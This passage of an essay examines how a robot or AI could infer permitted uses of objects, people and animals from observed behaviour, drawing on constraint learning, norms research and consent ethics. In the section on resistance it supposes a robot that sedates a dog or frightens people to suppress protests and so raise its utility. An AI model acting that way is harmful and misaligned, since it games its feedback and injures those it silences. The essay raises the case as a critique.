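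Even if physical trial cannot reveal permission, on this view watching other people can. A chair holds a sitter equally well whoever owns it, but its ownership affects who sits down. Watching is also safer than trying, because the observer doesn't have to sit on anything. And there is far more ordinary behaviour to learn from than correction, which happens only when somebody misuses a thing and another person sees it and objects.

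### Where people actually sit

A program that fits a virtual sitter to a room looks for every place a person could sit, which may include tables. In *Scene semantics from long-term observation of people*, Delaitre, Fouhey and colleagues (2012) set out to describe furniture by what people do near it. They point out that people sit on sofas more often than on tables, and sit differently on a sofa than on a chair.

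The researchers collected 146 time-lapse videos from YouTube, with about 400,000 frames. In each one, a fixed camera shows a room where people are having a party, cooking, cleaning or working. The large furniture mostly stays put, so they had to outline it only once per video. Their program could then gather hundreds of poses around the same sofa.

The program first looks for people who are standing, sitting or reaching, and estimates the positions of 14 body joints. It compares each pose with a set of typical poses. Around each joint it places a grid of nine cells, then measures how much of each cell the object covers. For typical pose k, joint j and cell c, it adds up the results over every detected person d:

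h(k, j, c) = Σ w(d) q(d, k) I(d, j, c)

I is the share of the cell that the object covers, q is how well the person's pose matches pose k, and w gives more weight to confident detections. The resulting numbers measure, for example, how often the object was behind the hips of a person leaning back. A separate classifier for each kind of object, such as a sofa or a bed, then learns which patterns go with it.

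The researchers tested the classifiers on videos that they had not used for training. The scores below are average precision. For sofas, for example, a classifier scores 100 if it ranks every sofa pixel above all other pixels.

| Object | Appearance and location | Poses only | Appearance and poses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sofa or armchair | 34 | 32 | 44 |
| Bed | 14 | 21 | 27 |
| Table | 17 | 16 | 22 |
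| Chair | 8.3 | 5.8 | 11 |
| Christmas tree | 72 | 20 | 76 |
| Average of all 11 classes | 35 | 30 | 43 |

Poses did nearly as well as appearance and location for sofas, and better for beds, even though the detectors found only about half of the people. Chairs remained difficult, perhaps because they are small and people move them around.

These scores show that data on behaviour helps a program name an object, but not that the behaviour is permitted. Still, the same records could distinguish two chairs that no physical test can tell apart. They would contain many seated poses for a kitchen chair and none for a roped-off antique of the same shape. Delaitre and colleagues had no reason to use this difference, since they wanted both to count as chairs.

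### A vase that nobody has broken

A robot may be able to learn from people's behaviour without seeing it. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, argue that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so the state of a room is evidence of what they want. In their example, Alice tells a robot to go to a purple door but forgets to mention the vase in its path. The vase is still intact although Alice has been walking around the room. If she did not care about it, she would probably have taken the shorter route and broken it by now.

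Their algorithm considers the histories that could have led to the present state:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(history | θ)

Here s₀ is the room as the robot finds it, and θ is a list of weights for how much Alice likes or dislikes things like broken vases. The sum covers every history that ends in s₀. The algorithm looks for the weights that best explain the room, given a prior belief about them. The robot then balances those weights against its assigned task.

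Shah and colleagues tried this in five small simulated worlds, and the robot behaved as they wanted in four. In one it walked around the vase, and in another it avoided a toy train running on a track. A comparison robot, programmed to keep everything as it had found it, broke the train at once to stop it from moving. In a third world, the first robot inferred from two apples in a basket that Alice wanted apples picked.

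The fourth world comes closest to permission. Alice had started with two batteries, one was now missing, and the toy train was running. The robot inferred that it could use the other battery to keep the train going. It also inferred that Alice disliked having batteries around, because that preference would explain the state of the room almost equally well.

In the fifth world, the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. She would have left it intact whether or not she cared about it, so the robot learned nothing from its condition and broke it on the way to the door. The robot did better without Alice's starting position, because its inference then included histories in which she would have had to walk around the vase.

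The method needed a full description of how each world worked and features that the researchers picked by hand. It is also better suited to breakage than to sitting. A broken vase stays broken, but a sturdy chair looks about the same after a hundred people have sat on it, so its condition is little evidence of whether sitting is allowed. Wear on the seat would be some evidence if the robot knew how fast that kind of seat wears.

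### A hundred visits without a sitter

The vase that Alice never went near illustrates a general point about absence. Suppose a camera records 100 visits to a room, and nobody sits on a certain object. Before watching, the observer thinks it equally likely that sitting there is forbidden or permitted. Assume that nobody sits on it if it is forbidden, and that if it is permitted, somebody sits on it during a share q of visits, independently each time. Bayes' rule then gives

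P(forbidden | no sitter in 100 visits) = 1 / (1 + (1 − q)¹⁰⁰)

| Visits with a sitter, if sitting is permitted | Chance of 100 visits without one | Probability that sitting is forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | 99.997% |
| 2% | 13.3% | 88.3% |
| 0.1% | 90.5% | 52.5% |

The 10% row might describe a comfortable chair at the end of a long gallery, where visitors are tired. The 0.1% row could describe a stone plinth in a corridor, which few people would think of sitting on. An observer would need to see about 2,000 visits without a sitter to become as suspicious of the plinth as they would after 100 such visits at the 2% rate. If nobody does something, that is evidence of a prohibition only where people would be tempted to do it, and the observer has to know how strong the temptation is.

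People also stay off things for reasons other than prohibition, since a seat may be wet or may wobble. Suppose the observer gives equal initial weight to three possibilities: sitting is forbidden, sitting is permitted but so unpleasant that nobody does it, and sitting is permitted and happens on 2% of visits. After 100 visits without a sitter, the probability that sitting is forbidden is 47%. More such visits can never raise it above 50%, because the seat would always be empty under either of the first two possibilities.

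### Rewards that experts pass up

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning turns this reasoning into an algorithm. The learner watches experts, who are people or programs that pursue a known goal well while following rules the learner does not know. If the experts pass up something that would have served their goal, the learner infers that a constraint stopped them.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) explains the procedure with a grid on which an expert walks to a goal. The learner is rewarded for shorter paths, so it first plans a direct one. The expert took a detour, so the learner marks as off limits the part of its own path that the expert avoided, then plans again. It repeats this until its path matches the expert's.

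An earlier paper made the choice of constraint a matter of probability. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that experts choose better paths more often, with probabilities proportional to the exponential of the reward:

P(path) ∝ e^R(path)

Adding a constraint removes some paths and shares their probability among the rest. If the removed paths had a total probability of q, each path that an expert took becomes 1/(1 − q) times as likely, and N recorded paths together become 1/(1 − q)ᴺ times as likely. The algorithm looks for the constraint that removes the most probability without removing any path an expert took. With q at 2% and 100 recorded paths, the combined factor is about 7.5, which raised the probability from 50% to 88% for an object that people would sit on during 2% of visits.

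Scobee and Sastry illustrate the idea with a general model of a car that allows speeds of up to 500 km/h and accelerations of up to 12 m/s². A particular car on a particular road never exceeds 100 km/h because of the speed limit, and never exceeds 4 m/s² because its engine is too weak. Their method would treat both limits as constraints, because they define constraints to include what is infeasible as well as what is prohibited. That makes sense if the aim is to predict the car, but a robot that has to determine what it may do needs to separate the two. If it has a stronger engine, it may accelerate faster than 4 m/s² but must still obey the speed limit.

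Even when everyone agrees about what to avoid, a constraint learned from an expert's behavior can reflect the expert's abilities. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, consider a driver who steers through a forest without hitting trees. She avoids the trees and every combination of position and speed from which she could no longer avoid a crash. They prove that a learner cannot tell from safe drives alone which of these is the real constraint, and that under ideal conditions it recovers the larger region. That region depends on the car, so a learner with better brakes would avoid some positions and speeds that are safe for it. Similarly, if frail visitors avoid a low sofa because they could not get up again, a robot may conclude that the sofa is off limits to everyone.

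Recent work has also tried to reduce the need for examples of rule-breaking. Many methods let the learner explore, which can break the rule it is trying to discover, or give it records of behaviour that may include violations. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) uses only records of experts who kept to the rules. The program learns roughly how the system moves from these records. It then generates small changes to the expert's behaviour that would have earned more reward, and treats them as probable violations.

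The program also uses a standard condition on the best choice under a constraint. Let c be negative where an action is allowed and zero at the boundary, and let λ be how strongly the constraint holds the expert back. Then

c ≤ 0, λ ≥ 0, λc = 0

A constraint affects the expert's choice only when she is at its edge. A museum visitor who leans against a rope to see a painting better shows where the limit is, while a visitor across the room shows very little. Zhang and colleagues report that their method produces safer behaviour than earlier methods that learn from fixed records, and uses less data. They tested it in simulations of robot control, and in the main setting the program had access to the reward.

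Other researchers are extending the approach to new kinds of input, such as visual demonstrations in *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning* (2026). But most methods still assume that the reward is known. Liu and colleagues explain that many combinations of rewards and constraints could account for the same behaviour. For example, an empty chair could be one that people like but are forbidden to use, or one that they are allowed to use but nobody likes.

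Watching people with different goals helps distinguish a rule against using something from a dislike of it. If tired visitors, children and photographers all have a reason to use a chair and all stay off it, dislike becomes a less plausible explanation. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) adopts a method that can learn from several tasks that share one constraint. The method trains a classifier to tell the states a reward-seeking learner visits from those the experts visit, but it still needs the reward for each task.

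One alternative in the survey by Liu and colleagues drops the reward and treats any behaviour outside the range of what experts have done as unsafe. A robot with this policy would be too cautious, like the robot that stays off every unapproved chair. It would not sit on a new park bench until it had seen somebody else do so.

Liu and colleagues note that researchers have mostly tested these methods in simulation. A more realistic test environment uses recorded traffic on German highways and requires cars to stay at or below 40 metres per second and at least 20 metres apart. These limits are useful for a self-driving car, but they do not show how well such a method would learn the rules for using other people's furniture in a house.

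### Where frequency misleads

Speeding is common on many roads and still illegal. Scobee and Sastry say their method can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it. If one recorded driver does 120 km/h on a road with a limit of 100, the method cannot infer the limit of 100, though it might infer a limit above 120. A different learner could allow for occasional violations. Suppose people sit on a forbidden chair during 0.5% of visits and on a permitted one during 2%. Starting from even odds, a hundred visits without a sitter make it 82% likely that sitting is forbidden, while one sitter in those visits lowers this to 53%. But if most people ignore the rule, as they may with a speed limit, such a model will infer that there is no rule.

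Other uses are permitted but rare. Eaton's fire extinguisher has never put out a fire, so a robot that had watched her kitchen for years would have seen no one use it. The calculation for absence handles this fairly well if the robot knows that people seldom need an extinguisher. The robot would then conclude almost nothing from the lack of use, but it also would not learn that it may use the extinguisher. A robot that treated all unfamiliar behaviour as unsafe would not use the extinguisher even during a fire.

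A use can also be common only among owners or staff. A receptionist may sit behind the front desk every day, so a count of sittings would make her chair seem open to everyone. Counting visitors separately would correct this. If visitors were allowed to use the chair and each one passing it had a 2% chance of sitting down, the chance that none of 500 would sit is about 1 in 24,000. Liu and colleagues describe a method that sorts recorded behaviour by type of expert and learns constraints for each type. This could separate staff from visitors without anyone labelling them, but a robot would still need to know which group's permissions apply to it, since it might be allowed behind the desk to clean but not to sit.

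Finally, people don't record many of the permitted uses of objects, because those uses are too ordinary to mention. Few people film themselves sitting on the stairs to tie a shoe. Delaitre and colleagues found their videos with searches such as "time-lapse party", and Christmas trees were frequent enough to be one of their eight classes of object. Suppose that people sit on an object during 2% of visits if sitting is permitted, but record only one sitting in a hundred. If a learner has accounts of 100 visits and none includes a sitter, the probability that sitting is forbidden rises from 50% to 50.5%. A learner that mistook those accounts for a complete record would arrive at 88%.

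### Petrified wood and unfamiliar berries

Psychologists distinguish descriptive norms, which are what people commonly do, from injunctive norms, which are what people approve or disapprove of. In *Crafting Normative Messages to Protect the Environment*, Robert Cialdini (2003) describes a field experiment that compared the two at Petrified Forest National Park in Arizona, where visitors were stealing pieces of fossilised wood.

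The researchers put secretly marked pieces of wood along the paths and varied the signs. One sign said that many past visitors had taken wood, changing the state of the forest, and showed several people taking it. Another asked visitors not to take wood and showed one person taking it, with a red circle and bar over the hand. Visitors stole 7.92% of the marked pieces with the first sign up and 1.67% with the second.

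The first sign was meant to discourage theft and presented the loss as bad. Yet theft was more than four times as high as with the sign that asked people to stop, probably because people take common behaviour as a guide to what they can do. Some visitors may have felt that taking a piece was acceptable, and others may only have concluded that they would get away with it. In either case, the number of thieves did not affect whether taking wood was permitted. A robot that learned from visitors to the park would be misled in the same way, and if it took wood too, it would add to the misleading evidence.

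Children sometimes infer what a group's members should do from what the group does. In *So It Is, So It Shall Be*, Roberts, Gelman and Ho (2017) told children aged 4 to 13 and adults about two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks, who did harmless things differently, such as eating different kinds of berries. They then asked participants to judge individuals who did or did not behave like their own group. Children disapproved of a Hibble who ate the Glerks' berries, though disapproval declined with age. A further study indicated that the judgement depended on what the group did, not merely on what one individual usually did.

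So the view describes something people do, and it may help explain how children pick up conventions that nobody teaches them. But the story contained no rule that Hibbles had to eat their own berries, and the children supplied one themselves. Older participants were less inclined to do this, which suggests that people learn, as they grow up, to tell when a regularity is not a rule.

### What people want and how well they pursue it

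An observer could try to judge what is permitted by what people want instead of by how often they do something. If a driver speeds but would prefer to keep to the limit, that preference may be a better guide than her speed. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that no amount of observed behaviour can reveal such preferences on its own.

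They divide a person into a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns her wants into behaviour, including all her biases and mistakes. Her behaviour π is then

p(R) = π

The observer knows the person's policy π and tries to find the planner p and the reward function R. But for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Someone who wants to sit on sofas and is good at getting what she wants acts exactly like someone who wants to avoid sofas and always does the opposite of what would serve her. More observation cannot help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

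Simplicity alone doesn't settle which explanation of a person's behaviour is right, though preferring the simplest one is the natural response. Simplicity here means the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner p and the reward function R. If p and R explain the behaviour, so do a planner that does the reverse and a reward function with every sign flipped, and this second pair takes hardly any more code. Some of the simplest explanations are also absurd. In one, the person wants nothing and just behaves as she does. In another, she gets a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for everything else, so she never makes a mistake.

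That last explanation is close to the crudest version of the view that common use shows permitted use. It treats every act as exactly what the person wanted, so it can't account for a driver who speeds but thinks she shouldn't. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic account of a person is more complicated because it has to specify her biases in detail. This remains a plausible conjecture, but they do prove that the absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be, given a reasonable programming language.

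Despite this result, a learner can still learn from behaviour, but it needs what are called normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people want or how rationally they act that observation alone cannot supply. Methods for inferring constraints already make such assumptions. Scobee and Sastry assume that people usually choose the better path and that the learner knows what makes a path better. Under those assumptions, a detour is evidence of a constraint, when it might otherwise be a habit or a mistake.

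The assumption that people choose well apart from random slips is often too strong, because many of their errors are systematic. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest using people's judgments of one another's rationality, which often agree. A learner could then treat a driver's late braking as a mistake if most people would call it one. It could also look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet. She may want to win money and think her hand is better than her opponent's, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think his hand is better. In one case she calculates from the cards, and in the other she studies his behaviour. However, an observer cannot inspect a person's reasoning directly, as it could by reading a program.

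To infer what is permitted from what people do, it would help to assume that people tend to hide what they expect others to object to. If drivers slow down when they see a police car, that suggests there is a speed limit, even if they all exceed it a minute later. Anyone who had seen the couple in Verona wait for the guard to leave before breaking the museum's rule could have guessed that the chair was off limits. The assumption can mislead, since people also hide things nobody would object to, such as plans for a surprise party.

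## People and animals that could be used but may not be

People almost never sit on strangers' laps, so an observer who counted where people sit would learn to avoid them, but not why. If a guest must stay off a glass table because it might crack, the owner could fit thicker glass and lift the ban. A stranger's lap or a sleeping dog can already hold a sitter, so making either one stronger would not make it available as a seat.

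### What the other does in return

Gibson thought that other animals and people offer the richest affordances in the environment. Unlike a chair, an animal moves of its own accord and responds to what people do. Gibson described this as "Behavior affords behavior". A buyer gives a seller the chance to sell only because the seller gives the buyer the chance to buy, and Gibson thought the same was true of mother and infant, and of predator and prey.

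What a person or animal affords depends partly on what they do next. A lap disappears when the person stands up, and a dog bearing someone's weight may walk off. Gibson warned that it is not always easy to see whether another person will give "caresses or blows". Someone who sits on another person's lap may get a hug from a friend or a shove from a stranger.

Some uses of a person's or animal's body don't require any response, though. If it is wrong to sit on a sleeping passenger's lap, it must be wrong for some reason other than her response.

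### Using someone and merely using them

Immanuel Kant's Formula of Humanity, from 1785, requires people to treat humanity always as an end and never merely as a means. The word "merely" matters because people routinely use one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* gives the example of waiters, who use customers to get tips, and customers, who use waiters to get food. On one definition it discusses, an agent uses another person if she intentionally does something to or with that person to reach a goal, and intends the person's presence or participation to help. By this definition, a passenger who sits on a stranger's knees is using the stranger, but one who squeezes past the knees to reach an empty seat is not, because the stranger is only in the way.

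Philosophers disagree about when using someone counts as merely using them. One proposal is that an agent merely uses someone who has no chance to prevent the use by refusing. This explains what is wrong with sitting on a sleeping stranger, but it also implies that a passer-by who resuscitates a collapsed jogger merely uses the jogger, who cannot refuse either. If the proposal covers only agents who themselves made the other person unable to refuse, it no longer applies to the passer-by, but it also fails to count a sexual assault as mere use if somebody else drugged the victim.

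Requiring actual consent gives the right answer about the drugged victim but the wrong one about a doctor who can save an unconscious patient only by enrolling him in a study of an experimental treatment. It also seems to forbid standing in a stranger's shadow to keep the sun out of your eyes.

Hardly anyone would mind a stranger standing in their shade. A natural explanation is that standing in someone's shade doesn't burden her, while sitting on her takes over part of her body. But this assumes that she has a claim over her body. Some philosophers include such claims in their definition of using someone merely as a means, which they define as using a person in a way that violates a duty owed to them. This definition can fit all these cases, but only for a reader who already knows what the duties are. It wouldn't help an agent that had to work out those duties from physical facts.

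### A pen, a painting and a pillow

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum (1995), in *Objectification*, distinguishes seven ways of treating a person as a thing. The three most relevant to laps are instrumentality, which is treating someone as a tool for one's own purposes; ownership, which is treating someone as something people can own, buy or sell; and violability, which is treating someone as something it is permissible to smash or break into. The other four are denying a person's autonomy, treating the person as inert, treating the person as interchangeable with others, and ignoring what the person feels.

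Even an object can be owned without being something its owner may break or treat merely as a tool. A ballpoint pen is a tool with an owner, and breaking it is at worst wasteful. A Monet painting has an owner too, but nobody should break it, and Nussbaum thinks it would be a bad attitude to see it merely as a tool. Most people take a similar view of their pets. She thinks owning an adult human being is different, because buying or selling a person already treats that person as a tool. She adds that slave owners, once they treated people this way, easily came to feel entitled to use a slave's body however they wished.

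Using a body can also be harmless. Nussbaum imagines lying on a bed with her lover and using his stomach as a pillow. She sees nothing wrong with this if he consents, or if he is asleep and she reasonably believes he would not mind, provided that it does not hurt him and she generally treats him as more than a pillow. A stranger asleep on a beach may have an equally comfortable stomach, but she would have no reason to believe he would not mind, and no relationship with him in which she treats him as more than a pillow.

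### What a nod permits

Consent can make an act permissible without changing the body. Hurd, in *Was the Frog Prince Sexually Molested?*, writes that consent daily "turns trespasses into dinner parties". Lawyers call the ability to give such consent a power. *Legal Powers in Private Law* (Essert, 2016) explains that people with such powers can change their legal circumstances merely by communicating an intention to do so. A friend who pats her knees and says "sit here" gives permission without making her legs any stronger. If her foot goes numb and she asks the sitter to get up, the permission ends, although her legs could still hold him.

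A person can give or withhold permission as she likes, even on a whim, and the permission covers only what she agrees to. *Permissive consent* gives the example of a train passenger who lets someone take the vacant seat beside her. That person may now sit there but may not borrow her newspaper, and nobody else has gained permission to take the seat.

The paper also describes three scenes in which a woman nods and offers her hand for a man to kiss. In the first he has asked, in the second he has threatened to kill her if she refuses, and in the third he is impersonating her lover. Her gesture looks the same each time, but she has given permission only in the first scene.

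Philosophers who hold a view called mentalism say that she consents in her mind, by silently dropping her objection, and that the nod only tells the man so. *Permissive consent* gives the counterexample of a woman who would very much like a suitor to kiss her hand, but tells him he may not because a richer suitor is watching. If he kisses it anyway, he wrongs her, whatever she has decided privately. This seems right. If consent requires an outward act, an observer has something to look for, whereas under mentalism permission could come and go without any outward sign. The observer must still find out whether a threat or a lie led to the act.

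Using someone may be wrong even with their genuine consent. Woodard argues in *Bad Sex and Consent* that sex can wrong a person who consented to it, for instance under psychological pressure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a rich man who offers to pay for a poor woman's children to attend excellent schools if she becomes his personal slave. She may fully understand the offer and accept it freely, but many people would still say that he merely uses her.

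### When nobody protests

An agent that relies on resistance tries things and stops when the dog growls or the person pushes it away. This works badly with animals and people who are less likely to resist. It might work fairly well with an alert dog or a confident adult, apart from the unwanted first attempt.

| Who the agent uses | What it observes | Why this misleads |
|---|---|---|
| A sleeping stranger | No reaction | She has had no chance to refuse |
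| A sedated dog | No reaction | The drug suppresses the response but does not prevent injury |
| A horse trained to stand still | Calm behaviour | It may have learned that moving away brings punishment |
| An intimidated servant | A smile and a "yes" | Refusing would cost him more than putting up with it |

An agent that tries to avoid protests also has a reason to produce this silence. Suppose that resting on a dog adds 1 to a robot's utility, a protest subtracts 10, and an alert dog protests 60% of the time. By the earlier formula, U = b − pc, the predicted utility is 1 − 0.6 × 10 = −5, so the robot stays off. If it sedates the dog first, the chance of a protest falls to zero and the utility rises to 1, the same as for a dog that is happy to be rested on. A robot trained this way on people could learn to frighten them into not protesting.

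Resistance can also mislead in the other direction, since people and animals sometimes resist acts that are permissible. A toddler may scream at a vaccination, and a dog may struggle while a vet pulls a thorn from its paw. An agent that treated every protest as a prohibition would withhold both treatments.

### Modelling the other's interests

The strongest reply is that a good learner would treat reactions only as evidence. From many growls, limps, requests and complaints, it could build a model of what hurts a dog and what a person wants to control, then apply that model when the dog is sedated or the person is asleep. Considerate people do something similar. Nussbaum's belief that her sleeping lover would not mind depends on it, and Gibson thought a child begins to be socialised only when she perceives what things offer to others as well as to herself. A learner with such a model could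 discount the servant's smile, and it would know that a sedated dog's ribs can still be injured.

The model would need to cover more than pain and pleasure. Pepper and Healey, in *Interspecies Justice*, argue that many animals also have an interest in shaping their own lives. They describe Esther, a 650-pound house pig who likes to root around in the garden, play with her toys and lie in the sun. They think it matters that Esther decides whether people groom her, regardless of how much she would enjoy it. This view also helps with the hard case of a robot light enough to sit on a sleeping stranger without waking her. The robot might do her no harm, but it would still have made a decision that was hers to make.

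The reply works up to this point, but it has a problem if the learner treats respect for another's choices as one more quantity to add up. Pepper and Healey discuss a competent patient who refuses life-saving surgery. On their account, the surgeon may not weigh her refusal against the years she would gain, because once she refuses, her own good no longer counts among the surgeon's reasons to operate. Suppose a robot surgeon scores those years at +100 and overriding her refusal at −30, so it operates. Its designers could raise the penalty to −150, but the robot would still operate on a younger patient who refused if the years she would gain scored +200.

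The woman with two suitors has said no to the kiss, even though a perfect model of her desires would predict that she would enjoy it. Likewise, a stranger on a train might be delighted to hold a tired child on her lap, but the parent has to ask her first.

An engineer could add rules that a refusal from someone competent to decide is final and that some uses require an actual "yes". The robot's model of welfare and agency would then be very useful, since it can help the robot notice fear or confusion behind an answer. But the rules come from people's moral judgement about who has authority over a body. The robot would not have derived them from its record of what hurts and what people want, or from how well a lap holds it.

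### When people may ride a horse

Horses are a harder case than laps, because anyone who watched people with horses would conclude that riding them is accepted. Riding depends on the public's acceptance, and the horse has no part in giving it. *Equestrianism's social license to operate* describes this acceptance as a virtual license that the public has begun to question because of the risks in horse sports.

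A horse cannot consent to a rider as a person could. Pepper and Healey argue that consent requires forming and communicating intentions about rights and duties, and that animals cannot do this. They think this is a greater obstacle than animals' lack of information. Animals can, however, assent to an activity by willingly going along with it, or dissent from it. If an animal is competent to decide the matter, as it may be about play or physical contact, its dissent gives it a right against interference.

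People who defend or criticise riding may appeal to ownership, welfare or rights. On a purely ownership-based view, the owner or whoever has hired the horse decides, as in Hume's example. On a welfare-based view, what matters is how the horse fares. A speaker quoted in Horse & Hound's *Focusing on welfare over animal rights* would ask whether an animal used for a given purpose can have a good life. She objects that a strict rights position ignores how animals benefit from contact with people. Rights-based views range from banning all such use to requiring the animal's assent in the way Pepper and Healey's argument suggests.

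The four columns below apply each view on its own to the question of whether the ride is permissible.

| Ride | Ownership | Welfare | Assent | Strict rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner rides a healthy horse that comes to be saddled | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The owner rides a healthy horse that backs away from the saddle | Yes | Yes, if its life is good | No | No |
| The owner rides a horse with a sore back that has learned to stand still | Yes | No | No | No |
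| A passer-by rides a healthy, willing horse without asking its owner | No | Yes | Yes | No |

If only the owner's permission mattered, an owner could ride a horse in pain, which hardly anyone now accepts. Permission still matters, because a passer-by who rides the horse without it wrongs the owner even if the horse is unharmed. Both the owner's permission and an acceptable life for the horse therefore seem necessary.

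Whether strict rights should overrule both is more contested. Horse & Hound reported that Professor Madeleine Campbell examined horse sport using rule-based ethics, utilitarianism and virtue ethics, and concluded that only an absolutist theory of rights rules it out. Her conclusion concerns whether horses may take part at all, so someone can accept it and still condemn how people treat them. *The Ethics of Horse Riding, Sports, and Leisure* (2022) looks at riding schools, competition grounds and livery yards. It accepts that some horses may enjoy being ridden in very specific circumstances, but finds that the industry too often reduces them to commodities.

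The welfare view and the assent view disagree about a horse that backs away. A lack of resistance is also hard to interpret, because a horse that stands quietly under the saddle may be willing or may have given up objecting. Riders can get better at telling the difference. Katherine Dashper, who studied amateur riding in the UK, found that people who pay attention to horses as individuals can develop rewarding partnerships with them, although always on terms that humans control. Torell Palmquist (2025) reports on a workshop of fifty equestrian experts, whose discussions pointed to a need for evidence-based training centred on the horse's welfare. They identified anthropomorphism as one obstacle, as when a rider mistakes a horse's stillness for gratitude.

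A rider might learn more about whether a horse is willing to be ridden by making it easier for the horse to refuse. If the horse can walk away from the saddle without punishment, and there is grass beyond an open gate, staying is better evidence of willingness than standing still while tied to a post. A robot could run the same test, but it would need to care about the result for some reason other than getting a ride.

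### The robot that cooks the cat

Some household rules are ones nobody would think to state, such as the rule against cooking the family cat. Northeastern University's *Building a better robot (that won’t feed you the cat)* reports an example from a lecture by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, whose slide showed the headline "Deranged Robot Cooks Kitty for Family Dinner". In the example, a domestic robot looking after hungry children sees an empty fridge and the family cat.

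The robot in Russell's example is right that the cat is edible, but it does not understand what he calls the balance between nutritional and sentimental value. It could not safely learn this by trial, since the family would correct it only after the cat was dead. In an article for Scientific American, Russell expects machines to learn human values by watching people and from the vast written and filmed record of people doing things while others react. That record rarely shows people deciding not to eat their cats, though it often shows people who love them.

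The case concerns many people. *Pets, Power and Legitimacy* (Healey and Pepper, 2025) cites a figure that more than half of the world's people live in a household with a pet. A pet's sentimental value covers only what its family would lose. A stray that nobody loved would have no sentimental value, so a robot that weighed sentiment against nutrition would cook it.

A robot that modelled the welfare and agency of animals would have a reason to spare the stray, and much the same reason to spare a hen that the family may be planning to roast. To do what the family expects, the robot would have to learn that the cat belongs to the household and the hen is food. A vegetarian might think the family is wrong to eat the hen.

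## Emergencies and improvised tools

The children in Russell's example were hungry, but they could have waited for someone to buy food. A more serious need can change what a person may do with other people's property. Someone trapped by a fire may break a window with a stranger's chair to get out, even though the chair is meant for sitting and the stranger has not agreed.

Repurposing, or using an object for something other than its intended function, is usually less dramatic than an emergency. A woman may put her own mug on a pile of papers to stop them from blowing away. But if she is a guest and wants to saw a plank across her host's dining chair, she should ask him first, because the saw could slip and damage it. The table compares what two simple agents would do, one that uses things only for their intended function and one that uses anything that physically serves its goal.

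| Use | Permitted? | Agent tied to intended function | Agent guided by affordance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One's own mug as a paperweight | Yes | Refuses | Goes ahead |
| A host's dining chair as a sawhorse, without asking | No | Refuses | Goes ahead |
| A stranger's chair to break a window in a fire | Yes | Refuses | Goes ahead |

The first agent is right only about the dining chair, while the second is right about the mug and the fire. The second agent doesn't deserve much credit for its better score, since it would break the window just as readily to get fresh air. To get all three cases right, an agent has to notice uses that nobody designed and know whether the owner must agree first.

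### A candle and a box of tacks

Knowing what an object is for sometimes keeps people from seeing other uses for it. In 1945 the psychologist Karl Duncker described a problem in which people had to use matches and a box of tacks to fix a candle to a vertical surface so that it could burn. The best solution was to use the box as a platform. People found this solution less often, and more slowly, when the box was full of tacks than when the tacks lay beside it. Duncker called the effect functional fixedness.

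In *Immunity to functional fixedness in young children*, German and Defeyter (2000) gave 60 children a version of the problem. The children had to help Bobo, a toy bear 10 cm tall, reach a toy lion on a shelf 30 cm above the floor. They had four small blocks, a wooden box 12 cm high and a few other objects, such as a pencil and a ball. A tower of blocks was high enough only if it stood on the overturned box. Half the children first saw the box with the blocks and other objects inside it, and the rest saw it empty.

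| Age | Used the box (seen full) | Average time | Used the box (seen empty) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 44.5 s | 80% | 55.8 s |
| 6 | 60% | 113.8 s | 90% | 50.7 s |
| 7 | 40% | 115.3 s | 89% | 28.9 s |

The oldest children were the fastest when the box was empty and the slowest when it was full. Each percentage comes from only nine or ten children, and the times cover only those who solved the problem, but German and Defeyter report the same pattern in later work with 100 children. There, 18% of the 7-year-olds used the box after seeing it full and 89% after seeing it empty, compared with 64% and 65% of the 5-year-olds.

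German and Defeyter attribute the 5-year-olds' flexibility to their looser idea of function, which leaves them no official use to set aside. They also consider that the youngest children might not know what boxes are for, but this is less likely because children can demonstrate the functions of everyday objects from about age 2. Munoz Rubke (2018) describes fixedness as knowledge of an object's function interfering with the mechanical knowledge that would suggest other uses.

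A robot that stored only one purpose for each object could therefore be worse at improvising than a 5-year-old. The children did not have to think about permission, though, because the experimenter had told them the things belonged to Bobo, and they were using the box to help him.

### Warming a pizza in a hotel room

*MacGyver* (Tian, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) is a set of 1,683 everyday problems, also used to test whether language models can find unusual uses for objects. GPT-4 drafted each problem and then made it harder, first by adding a detail that ruled out an earlier solution and then by adding unhelpful objects. Human checkers judged 1,306 of the problems solvable, and 1,073 of those required an unconventional use of some object.

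In one problem, a hotel guest wants to heat leftover pizza without a microwave. The room has foil, an electric kettle, a hairdryer, an iron that must not touch the pizza, and a few other things. GPT-4 suggested wrapping the pizza in foil and heating it with steam from the kettle. A human participant suggested ironing the foil-wrapped pizza, which is more efficient.

On a sample of 323 problems, a randomly chosen person's answer was correct 65.1% of the time, compared with 35% to 42% for most of the language models. Tian and colleagues examined 200 of GPT-4's infeasible solutions. The most common error, at 42.4%, was using a tool in a way that could not work, such as stapling tape onto broken glasses. Prompting GPT-4 to list what each object affords before planning raised its share of efficient solutions by 6.5 percentage points.

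These models are long out of date, so their scores don't show what current models can do. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) reuses the problems to study originality. Its prompt likewise includes instructions to list unconventional uses for each tool, then check the plan against physical, logical and contextual constraints.

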